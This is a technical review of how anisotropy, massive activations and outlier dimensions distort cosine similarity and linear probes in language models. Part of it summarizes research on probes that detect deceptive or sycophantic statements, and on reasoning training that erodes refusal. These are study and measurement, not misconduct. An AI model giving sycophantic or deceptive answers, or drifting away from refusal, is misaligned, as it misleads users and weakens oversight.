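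Bernas and colleagues link token frequency to dominant directions instead. They tracked token embeddings across training checkpoints and measured how far each one was from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their averages, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1.

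Their theory treats representations as points near a curved surface. A small patch of such a surface looks flat. As points get closer to the centre of their cluster, the effect of curvature on their observed distribution shrinks with the square of their distance from it. Tightly clustered points therefore appear to lie along a few flat, or tangent, directions.

Bernas and colleagues then estimated such directions from hidden states during training and compared them with the gradients. The gradients had unusually high energy along these directions, which also accounted for more of the gradients' unevenness than control subspaces of the same size did. If updates concentrate on directions that are already prominent, training could make those directions dominant. However, the comparison doesn't establish whether the prominent directions or the concentrated gradients came first. The theory also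 makes the strong assumption that an embedding's movement between checkpoints shows how representations scatter around an ideal position.

### How feed-forward blocks create massive activations

Massive activations have the most detailed explanation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models, starting with the first token. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. For this token, attention reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, which turns its hidden state towards a particular trigger direction. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation in first position. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations this way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

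An early feed-forward block then amplifies the token. These blocks compute two linear functions of the input, pass one of them through a nonlinear function called SiLU, and multiply the results. For the tokens in question, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so the output is approximately quadratic:

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

Here x is the normalized hidden state, s is the trigger direction, and λ_k is the gain for coordinate k. Doubling the alignment of x with s quadruples the output. Only a few coordinates have a high gain, and they share almost the same trigger direction, so they reach extreme values together, in nearly fixed proportions.

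The residual stream carries these values forward. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in the second layer and remain until the second-to-last layer, where a feed-forward block adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same kind of sudden jump in Qwen3-4B, at layer 7. They give normalization a larger role, because its learned scaling factors in that layer enlarge the first token's hidden state before the feed-forward block amplifies it further. After this layer, the hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input. Qwen3-4B doesn't begin every input with the same special token, so this constancy must arise inside the model.

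The block design affects the size of massive activations but is not their only cause. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. The standard version reached a maximum activation of 3,818. The maximum fell to 688 when they replaced the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers, and to 637 when they replaced them with more attention layers. In the modified models, the extreme values built up gradually over many layers.

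### From massive activations to attention sinks

In the simplified form that Sun and colleagues use, the normalization before each block gives every hidden state the same length:

normalized h = √d · h / ‖h‖

If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, two equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size, its length is about 1,416. Normalization shrinks the two large coordinates to about 45 and the others to about 0.045. Without the extreme values, the others would have stayed near 1. This almost removes the information specific to the token. The hidden states of two tokens with the same pair of extreme values have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, even if they differ in every other coordinate.

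The next attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector from all such tokens and computes nearly the same key for each. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the other keys. These heads send much of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, weight that isn't useful elsewhere can go to the sink. Sun and colleagues found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mainly to nearby tokens.

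Massive activations support attention sinks in standard models, but either can exist without the other. The table shows some of the variants Sun and colleagues trained. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
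| Block outputs normalized; inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gated according to the current hidden state, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only from token 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalization nearly eliminated massive activations, but attention sinks remained common. Leaving short contexts out of the loss reduced sinks, but massive activations remained. Adding gates let the model turn down an attention head's output directly, and both largely disappeared. None of these changes made predictions worse, so a model trained without massive activations can perform just as well.

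### Growth during training

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, limits how large massive activations become. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a model from a point near the peak of its activations. With weight decay, the median activation at the attention-sink token fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate, while the largest activation was noisier and levelled off. The median kept rising when they trained without weight decay. Across a range of settings, the peak of the largest activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient. Sun and colleagues similarly found that turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

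Adam counteracts weight decay by amplifying gradients that are small but persistent. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that maintain the large coordinates were about a hundred times too weak to offset the decay. But Adam divides by the typical size of past gradients, and the resulting updates exceeded the decay.

The Adam optimizer may also explain why extreme values concentrate in single coordinates, even though the architecture does not favour them. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues that ruled out layer normalization and finite numerical precision as causes and attributed the concentration to Adam. They also cite Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer and did not get the usual outliers.

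Chance largely determines which coordinates become extreme. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no overlap among their three largest coordinates at the sink. In the run that McClendon and colleagues followed in detail, the final three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. A list of extreme coordinates from one run is therefore useless for another, even with the same architecture.

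### Hybrid models

Many recent models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these hybrids peak immediately before each full attention layer. In models with one full attention layer in every twelve, the peak fell in that position at least 99.4% of the time. When they trained small models with the full attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with it.

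The size of activations between peaks depends on how often full-attention layers occur. In one family of hybrids with 1.3 billion parameters, activations between two peaks averaged 18% of the smaller peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. Neighbouring layers in a hybrid can therefore differ greatly in their largest activations, so the choice of layer for a probe matters more.

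Output gates on the full attention layers made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. Qwen3.5 models combine linear attention with such gates, which is a likely reason Chen and colleagues measured much lower maximum activations in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen3.

### What happens when outlier dimensions are disabled

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence that models depend on outlier dimensions. In BERT-style models, each layer ends with a normalization step that has a learned scale and bias for every coordinate. The researchers set both to zero for one or two outlier dimensions in all layers, which changed at most 48 parameters in the base-sized models. In RoBERTa, this raised the loss at predicting masked words from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.00. In BERT-base, scores on language understanding tasks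 fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. GPT-2 was less sensitive. Disabling its most important dimension raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six dimensions together increased its perplexity more than 300-fold.

The trained BERT model relied on its two outlier dimensions, but further training mostly made up for their loss. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning the model for a task, its final scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than usual.

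Models use these dimensions partly for attention. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the same two dimensions, BERT's heads in the layer they examined stopped concentrating on special tokens and punctuation. In hybrid models, Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates at the input to each full attention layer, and average accuracy fell by 22 to 64% of its normal value. Both interventions set coordinates to zero, which removed a constant value along with any variation around it, so the results don't show which of the two the model needed.

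Researchers still dispute whether models would develop these outliers under any design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested the idea that they arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and the final answer. Vemula gave small models a separate output channel that layers could add to but not overwrite, and an outlier appeared there too. At 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model, but the outlier was more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the channel increased the concentration further.

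Vemula concludes that the outliers are functional, but the model may have just copied the outlier from the working memory into the new channel. The mapping between them starts out as an exact copy, and the outlier is in the same coordinate in both. Sun and colleagues trained variants without large activations and without increasing perplexity, which is stronger evidence that the extreme size is unnecessary if training starts without it.

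A trained model's computations can depend on these coordinates even when they distort an analyst's results. A massive activation at the first token barely changes from text to text, but it can dominate an average over tokens. Outlier dimensions that follow word frequency differ between texts, and can separate two classes merely because one uses rarer words. An analyst can subtract or rescale such coordinates in a stored copy of the hidden states without affecting the model. But changing them while the model runs, either by deleting them or by adding a steering vector with a large component along them, can disrupt attention throughout the later layers. The model's behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept being studied.

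## How anisotropy distorts cosine similarity

The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(a, b) = a₁b₁ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) + a₂b₂ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) + … + a_d b_d / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Each term is one coordinate's contribution to the cosine, so we can compare the terms to see which coordinates make it high. In the toy model, coordinate 1 accounts for essentially all of the average cosine of 0.96. The other 99 coordinates have a mean of zero, so their terms cancel out over many pairs.

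Some trained models come close to this. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) computed each coordinate's contribution to the cosine for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four models with 768 coordinates. In the most anisotropic layers, one to three coordinates usually supplied more than 80% of the average cosine. In Word2vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate supplied much more than 10%.

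A coordinate can raise the average cosine without making cosine uninformative. If coordinate 1 of the toy model always equalled 50, every cosine would be close to 0.96, but the differences between pairs would still come from the other 99 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the original cosines' variance the new ones explained.

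| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variance explained without top one | Variance explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% | 97% | 35% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 98% | 3% | 2% |

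In layer 11 of BERT and layer 12 of XLNet, a single coordinate determined which pairs of representations had high cosine similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, one coordinate contributed 76% of the average cosine similarity, but most of the differences between pairs remained after it was removed.

These coordinates often track position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. When Timkey and van Schijndel set these coordinates to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the next-token predictions barely changed. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling outlier dimensions did much more damage, but they disabled them in every layer at once.

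### What standardization changed

Removing the five coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity makes two occurrences of the same word clearly more similar than two random words in every layer of GPT-2. This overturns an observation by Ethayarajh, who used all the coordinates and found hardly any difference in the upper layers. His result had suggested that context almost replaced the word's identity there.

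Timkey and van Schijndel then tested several corrections against human similarity ratings. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, computed cosines for 4,577 word pairs, and compared how the cosines and the ratings ranked the pairs. Standardization improved the agreement in nearly every layer, but not in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates had very high variance as well as a large mean. Removing the top seven principal components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

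Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers of these models lose general knowledge of word meaning. After standardization, the last layers agreed with the human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so most of the apparent loss was caused by the way it was measured.

All four models date from 2018 and 2019, and the result may not hold for newer models. Some, such as OLMo-3-7B, have no coordinate that dominates the variance. When a dominant direction is spread across many coordinates, as in the diagonal example, splitting the cosine by coordinate does not single out any of them, and standardization does not help.

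### Hidden states, mean differences and probe weights

Researchers also take cosines between mean differences and between the weight vectors of probes. A common offset inflates the cosine of two hidden states, but it cancels in a mean difference. If every hidden state contains the same vector c, then

(μ₁ + c) − (μ₀ + c) = μ₁ − μ₀

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested models that generate both text and images. In the middle layers of one of them, UniAR, two random hidden states from text had a mean cosine of 0.75. One from text and one from an image still had a mean cosine of 0.65, even though text and images occupied separate regions. The average hidden state for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Each medium has its own offset,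 which is removed by subtracting within that medium. The happy-minus-sad difference computed from images had a cosine of 0.47 with the one computed from sentences.

The cancellation can fail if the experimenter first scales every hidden state to length 1. Each class average then contains the offset multiplied by that class's average of 1/‖h‖, which can differ between the classes. Suppose coordinate 1 equals 100 for every text, and the remaining coordinates average zero but have a combined length of 75 for texts with the concept and 30 for texts without it. The full lengths are 125 and about 104. After scaling, coordinate 1 is 0.80 for texts with the concept and 0.96 for the others, so the mean difference has a component of −0.16 along a coordinate that was identical in all texts. Zeng and colleagues scaled hidden states to length 1 when comparing the states themselves, because text states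 were about 19 times as long as image states in one model. They computed the steering vectors from unscaled states, so the offset still cancelled in those vectors.

Subtracting means does not cancel uneven variance. The toy model's concept shifts coordinate 1 by 4 and coordinate 2 by 2. If a second concept shifts coordinate 1 by 4 and coordinate 3 by 2, the two mean differences have a cosine of 16/20 = 0.8. But a shift of 4 is less than half a standard deviation on coordinate 1, while a shift of 2 is two standard deviations on coordinate 2 or 3. Each concept is therefore detectable almost entirely from the coordinate that the other does not shift.

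A probe's intercept can absorb the offset, so the offset does not directly affect the probe's weights. But a weight of 1 on coordinate 1 makes the score vary ten times as much across texts as a weight of 1 on coordinate 2, and ordinary cosine treats the two weights as equal.

### Deriving the right weighting

For probes, the natural question is whether two of them score texts alike. Let probes A and B give each hidden state the scores w_A · h and w_B · h. By the definition of covariance, the scores have covariance w_AᵀΣw_B and variances w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B, so their correlation is

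corr = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the cosine formula with Σ inserted into every product, and intercepts do not affect it. It is exact for any distribution of hidden states, provided Σ is their covariance on the texts used to compare the scores.

Two probes' scores can be highly correlated even when the ordinary cosine between their weights is low. Suppose both probes put a weight of 1 on a coordinate with variance 100, and each puts a weight of 3 on a different coordinate with variance 1, with all three coordinates uncorrelated. Their ordinary cosine is 1/10, but their scores correlate at 100/109, or 0.92. In a space with thousands of coordinates, many small disagreements on low-variance coordinates can make two nearly interchangeable probes look unrelated.

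The formula also depends on centring. The cosine between two lists of raw scores would use Σ + μμᵀ instead of Σ, which brings the offset back. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found the same problem when they compared ways of scoring how well a concept describes a neuron. Correlation was best at identifying the correct descriptions. Cosine was a close second but was very sensitive to the neuron's average activation.

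For mean differences, the matching formula comes from whitening. Whitening replaces h with z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), so that the cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction. A mean difference Δ becomes Σ^(−1/2)Δ, which measures the shift in standard deviations. The ordinary cosine of two whitened differences is

cos = Δ_AᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_B / √(Δ_AᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_A · Δ_BᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_B)

Probe weights transform the opposite way. To give the same scores on whitened states, w has to become Σ^(1/2)w, and the ordinary cosine of two such vectors is the correlation formula above. Both formulas are therefore cosines in the whitened space. When each probe is the Fisher discriminant w = Σ⁻¹Δ, they give the same number:

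w_AᵀΣw_B = Δ_AᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹Δ_B = Δ_AᵀΣ⁻¹Δ_B

This requires Σ to be invertible and the same throughout. The table applies each formula to the two toy concepts, using the within-class covariance as Σ.

| Formula | Mean differences Δ | Fisher weights Σ⁻¹Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.80 | 0.0004 |
| Weighted by Σ | 0.998 | 0.038 |
| Weighted by Σ⁻¹ | 0.038 | 0.000004 |

Ordinary cosine similarity makes the same pair of concepts look nearly identical or unrelated, depending on which vectors the researcher compares. The two matched formulas both give 0.038.

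The 0.998 in the table is the correlation between the scores h · Δ_A and h · Δ_B, and it is high because the noise of coordinate 1 dominates both. A researcher who uses raw mean differences as probes should therefore expect their scores to move together, even though the concepts barely overlap. Researchers have called one of the two formulas "Mahalanobis cosine" and the other "whitened cosine", but either term could describe both.

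Neither formula measures whether two steering vectors have similar effects, because those effects depend on the later layers, and Σ contains no information about them. Zeng and colleagues compared the ordinary cosine between text and image steering vectors with how well each vector worked in the other medium. Over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation was 0.38. It was 0.76 for UniAR's text vectors applied to images, but slightly negative for the same transfer in the other two models.

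### Truthfulness probes

The largest test of the Σ formula concerns whether language models have a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements. Five datasets covered statements that were true or false by definition, by empirical fact, by logic, within a fictional world, or ethically. In a sixth, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. In a seventh, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements broke the user's expectation. The last three were existing tests of deception.

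Ying and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset, using hidden states from layer 33 averaged over tokens, and tested it on every other dataset. They compared each probe's AUROC on a test dataset with its similarity to the probe trained on that dataset. Covariance-weighted cosine, with Σ taken from the test data, accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

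Ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of probes, whether or not they transferred. A probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on agreeing with users reached only 0.60 on definitions. In a 2025 study by Azizian and colleagues, which Ying and colleagues cite, ordinary cosine correlated with transfer at only 0.59. Low cosines had been taken as evidence that models represent truth separately for each task, but they are much weaker evidence if probes that transfer also have cosines near zero. Models may still represent some forms of truth differently, since the probes for factual truth failed on sycophantic answers and their weighted cosines were also low.

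Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the tight linear fit to future work, but the algebra explains much of it. If the probe trained on the test dataset is a Fisher discriminant, w_B = Σ⁻¹Δ_B, then w_AᵀΣw_B equals w_A · Δ_B, the gap between the average scores that probe A gives to true and false test statements. Dividing by √(w_AᵀΣw_A) expresses this gap in standard deviations of A's scores. If those scores are normally distributed with equal variance in each class, AUROC depends only on this ratio and increases with it. The remaining factor depends only on the test dataset, and it probably varied little here because every probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset.

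The probes in the experiment were logistic regressions, so the identity holds only approximately. Even so, because of the identity, the 0.98 is better evidence for the choice of formula than for its ability to predict AUROC. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on labelled texts from the test dataset, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

Ordinary cosine failed most severely in simulations. Ying and colleagues generated artificial data with 500 to 1,000 coordinates but few effective dimensions, and built probes at various angles to a Fisher discriminant. Across five distributions, including normal, heavy-tailed and skewed ones, the weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.957, while the R² for ordinary cosine ranged from 0.553 down to 0.012. The often-quoted drop to 0.01 is the worst of these five artificial cases. In the language model, ordinary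 cosine was a mediocre guide but still somewhat useful.

### Reasoning and safety directions

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used the Σ⁻¹ formula in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) to study why training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe, working with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Their safety direction was the mean difference between conversations that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance, across 520 harmful requests. For their reasoning direction, they took the mean difference between correct and incorrect solutions in each of four problem sets and averaged the results.

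The weighted cosine between the two was positive in the early layers and negative in later ones. It fell from 0.47 in the first layer to about −0.2 in the deep layers of the smaller model, and from 0.26 to −0.75 in the larger model. Zhu and colleagues interpret the negative values as a conflict, in which better reasoning moves hidden states away from refusal.

The formula matches the vectors, but the estimate of Σ is weak because it came from 600 hidden states in a space of 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions. A sample of that size has no variance in at least 1,449 directions of the smaller space and 2,985 of the larger. To make Σ invertible, Zhu and colleagues added 0.001 to the variance in every direction. The inverse therefore gives a weight of 1,000 to each direction with no sample variance, compared with about 1 for a direction with variance 1.

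The 600 states came from bare prompts, but the two mean differences came from completed refusals and mathematical solutions. The refusals and solutions probably differ in directions that the prompts did not cover. The cosine could depend mostly on those directions, and its size could depend on the arbitrary 0.001. Repeating the calculation with other values in place of 0.001, or with tens of thousands of texts, would show whether the negative sign is stable.

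Fine-tuning results support the interpretation in one of the two models. After training on reasoning problems, the larger model's hidden states moved away from refusal in all five layers that Zhu and colleagues identified as most relevant to safety. In the smaller model, the movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged close to zero.

### Word-association tests before and after whitening

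Cosines between hidden states are also the basis of a common test for social bias. The Word Embedding Association Test asks, for example, whether names typical of one group are closer to pleasant words than names typical of another. For each name w, it computes

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over pleasant words a − average of cos(w, b) over unpleasant words b

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average s(w), divided by the standard deviation of s(w) over all the names.

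As in the example with coordinate 1, a common offset need not cancel when the test subtracts one average from another, because cosine first scales every vector to length 1. The score s(w) is the dot product of a scaled name vector and a difference between averages of scaled vectors. If pleasant words have longer vectors than unpleasant ones, part of s(w) reflects that difference in length.

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten standard versions of WEAT on seven models, before and after whitening. They estimated the mean and covariance from up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text per model. Of the 70 results, 12 were statistically significant only before whitening and 10 only afterwards. Whitening did not change whether the other 48 were significant.

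| Model and test | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2, mental and physical illness with temporary and permanent | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| GPT-2, mathematics and arts with male and female terms | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| GloVe, European-American and African-American names with pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.95 | 0.24 |
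| Word2vec, male and female names with career and family | 1.89 | 1.81 |

GPT-2's score for mathematics and arts counted as stable because it was not significant before or after whitening, even though its sign reversed. Whitening changed the significance or shifted d by more than 0.5 for 29 of the 70 results.

Mean cosine poorly predicted which models' results would change. Five of ten tests changed significance for GPT-2 (mean cosine 0.997), compared with one for RoBERTa (0.954) and three for Word2vec (0.059). The effect depends on how the words in a test lie relative to the offset and the dominant directions, which an average over random pairs does not measure.

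### Is the whitened result the true one?

The weighted cosine is the right formula for comparing two probes because it equals the correlation between their scores. No similar derivation shows which formula to use for the similarity of two words. Whitening gives the word vectors equal variance in every direction, but this doesn't establish that they represent meaning better, and whitening can also create structure by amplifying noise. Justifying it therefore requires evidence other than the geometry of the vectors.

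Ono and colleagues test whether whitening brings cosine similarity closer to human similarity ratings. GPT-2 improved substantially, with its rank correlation with human ratings rising from 0.26 to 0.62 on one set of word pairs and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. GloVe also improved on all three benchmarks, but word2vec got slightly worse on two of them. Two models trained specifically to give similar sentences similar vectors showed no significant change on word pairs, and their correlations on sentence pairs fell from 0.84 to 0.79 and from 0.85 to 0.81. For word2vec and these two sentence models, the benchmarks give little reason to prefer the whitened bias scores, although whitening changed several of those scores.

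Ono and colleagues also use known human associations to argue that the raw hidden states are distorted. People reliably associate flowers with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones, but the raw hidden states don't show these effects. Whitening made the expected effect appear in four of six such tests on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. However, 8 of the 12 effects that disappeared after whitening came from tests with racially typical names, which also copy well-established findings in people. If agreement with human results is the standard, losing these effects counts against whitening. A model need not share people's racial associations, but the tests are supposed to find out whether it does.

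The outcome may also depend on choices that Ono and colleagues did not vary, such as the reference text and the small constant they added to the variances. They recommend reporting raw and whitened scores side by side. When the two disagree, how much to trust the whitened score depends on the model. The reversal of GPT-2's weapons result is well supported, because its whitened cosines tracked human judgements of similarity and its raw cosines barely did. The disappearance of two gender effects from Word2vec is much less well supported, because its raw cosines already tracked those judgements about as well as the whitened ones.

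## How uneven variance changes what a linear probe finds

Uneven variance can make the cosine between two probes misleading while leaving the predictions of both intact. One kind of probe is even immune to it. Take a least-squares probe, which chooses w and b to minimize the average squared difference between w · h + b and a label of 0 or 1, with no penalty on the weights. Now replace every hidden state h with h′ = Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t is any fixed vector. Each probe on the original states has a counterpart on the new ones that gives every text the same score:

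w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and b′ = b − w′ · t

The probe can therefore produce the same scores on both versions of the data, so the scores with the smallest error are also the same. Standardization and whitening both have the form Ah + t, so neither changes this probe's predictions. The same holds for logistic regression without a penalty, provided its loss has a minimum, because the loss depends only on the scores.

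Probing experiments rarely meet these conditions. Researchers usually penalize large weights and often have fewer texts than coordinates, and some stop training early. These can all make the result depend on the scale of the hidden states. Some researchers also leave out the intercept, which can make the result depend on the hidden states' common offset.

### How a penalty treats each principal component

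If we divide a coordinate by 10, its weight must grow tenfold to have the same effect on the score, and a penalty on squared weights then charges 100 times as much for it. For least squares, we can work out the consequences exactly. Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared errors over n texts plus λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With centred data, setting the derivative to zero gives

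(nΣ + λI)w = n · c

where c holds the covariance of each coordinate with the label. Along the principal components, Σ is diagonal, so each weight has its own formula:

w_k = c_k / (s_k² + λ/n)

Here s_k² is the variance along component k, and c_k is that component's covariance with the label. Without the penalty, the component's weight would be c_k / s_k². The penalty multiplies this weight by s_k² / (s_k² + λ/n). If λ/n is 10, a component with a variance of 100 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with a variance of 1 keeps 9%.

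The formula also connects two directions from earlier sections, the mean difference Δμ and the Fisher discriminant. For labels of 0 and 1, c is proportional to Δμ. With no penalty, the probe has the direction of the Fisher discriminant, which corrects for the spread within each class. As λ grows, s_k² matters less, and the probe turns towards Δμ.

In the toy model, these two directions give very different answers. The mean difference puts a weight of 4 on coordinate 1 and 2 on coordinate 2. The average scores of the two classes then differ by 4 · 4 + 2 · 2 = 20, but the standard deviation of the score within a class is √(4² · 100 + 2² · 1), or about 40. When scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes,

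AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 · standard deviation))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference gives 0.64, which looks like a concept the model barely represents. The Fisher discriminant uses weights of 0.04 and 2 and reaches 0.93. The concept was readable all along, but the noise on coordinate 1 hid it.

The table shows what happens between these extremes, assuming enough texts to estimate every mean and covariance exactly.

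| λ/n | AUROC, raw coordinates | AUROC, standardized coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Standardizing first is equivalent to keeping the raw coordinates and multiplying each squared weight in the penalty by that coordinate's variance. The penalty then no longer gives coordinate 1 an advantage over coordinate 2.

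Standardization does less when a dominant direction is spread over many coordinates. In the diagonal example, where all 100 coordinates rise and fall together, it divides every variance by 2 and leaves the correlations unchanged. With λ/n at 1, the dominant component keeps 98% of its weight after standardization, and each of the others keeps 33%, down from 50% before.

The same λ can also have a negligible effect in one model and a severe effect in another. With λ = 1 and 144 texts, λ/n is about 0.007. A component with a variance of 0.01, about the average per coordinate in LLaMA-3.1-8B, would keep 59% of its weight. In Gemma-3-12B, whose coordinates vary far more, the penalty would have almost no effect. A researcher who compares probe accuracy across models at one fixed λ is therefore partly comparing the scales of their hidden states.

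Penalties are still useful when there are few texts, because the estimate of c_k is then noisy and dividing it by a very small variance amplifies the noise. A penalty limits this by suppressing low-variance components, but the probe can then miss a concept that lies in them.

### Early stopping, few texts and missing intercepts

Stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty. If gradient descent starts from zero weights and minimizes half the mean squared error with step size η, the weight on component k after T steps is

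w_k = (c_k / s_k²) · (1 − (1 − η s_k²)ᵀ)

where the final T is an exponent. Components with high variance reach their final weights first. They also limit the step size, because training diverges if η exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance. In the toy model that limit is about 0.019. With η = 0.01, the probe fits the dominant component almost completely in one step, but takes about 116 steps to reach 90% of the final weight on the component that holds most of coordinate 2. After a single step, its direction is exactly the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.64.

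When there are fewer texts than coordinates, many weight vectors usually fit the training labels perfectly. Least-squares software typically returns the shortest of them, and which one is shortest depends on the coordinates' units. If a probe can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression may have no finite solution without a penalty, because larger weights always lower the loss, as *RAPTOR* (2026) describes. *RAPTOR* therefore uses a penalty and sets its strength on validation data for each model, layer and concept.

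Without an intercept, the argument still holds for rescaling but not for shifts. Least squares then uses Σ + μμᵀ in place of Σ, so it treats the squared offset as variance. With balanced labels of −1 and 1, this barely lowers the toy model's AUROC (0.921 instead of 0.925), because coordinate 1 adds little information. But if the concept shifted coordinate 1 by 40 instead of 4, omitting the intercept would lower the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.95, because the large offset would make the probe put too little weight on its most informative coordinate.

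### Does standardizing the inputs matter in practice?

Several recent probing studies standardize, for somewhat different reasons. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained logistic probes to detect answers that retrieved documents do not support. They argue that an equal penalty on all weights under-regularizes high-variance coordinates, as the ridge formula implies. *RAPTOR* standardizes to keep a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the choice of penalty. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, say that unscaled high-variance dimensions would dominate the penalty. This is imprecise, because such dimensions need only small weights and so contribute less to the penalty.

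Other reasons for standardizing concern training. The concern in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, is that large hidden states dominate the optimizer's steps, so accuracy reflects their scale more than the information in them. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) standardize so that optimization behaves similarly across layers. They note that this does not change whether a linear probe with an intercept can separate the classes, which is the invariance argument again.

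*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared results with and without standardization, but it used a random forest, so the comparison gives no evidence about how much standardization matters for a penalized linear probe. The random forest predicted from a hidden state whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. Across six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, its performance was virtually identical with and without standardization. Each branch of a random forest's decision trees compares one coordinate with a threshold, and rescaling the coordinate simply rescales the threshold. In theory, standardization should therefore make no difference to a random forest, however uneven the variances are.

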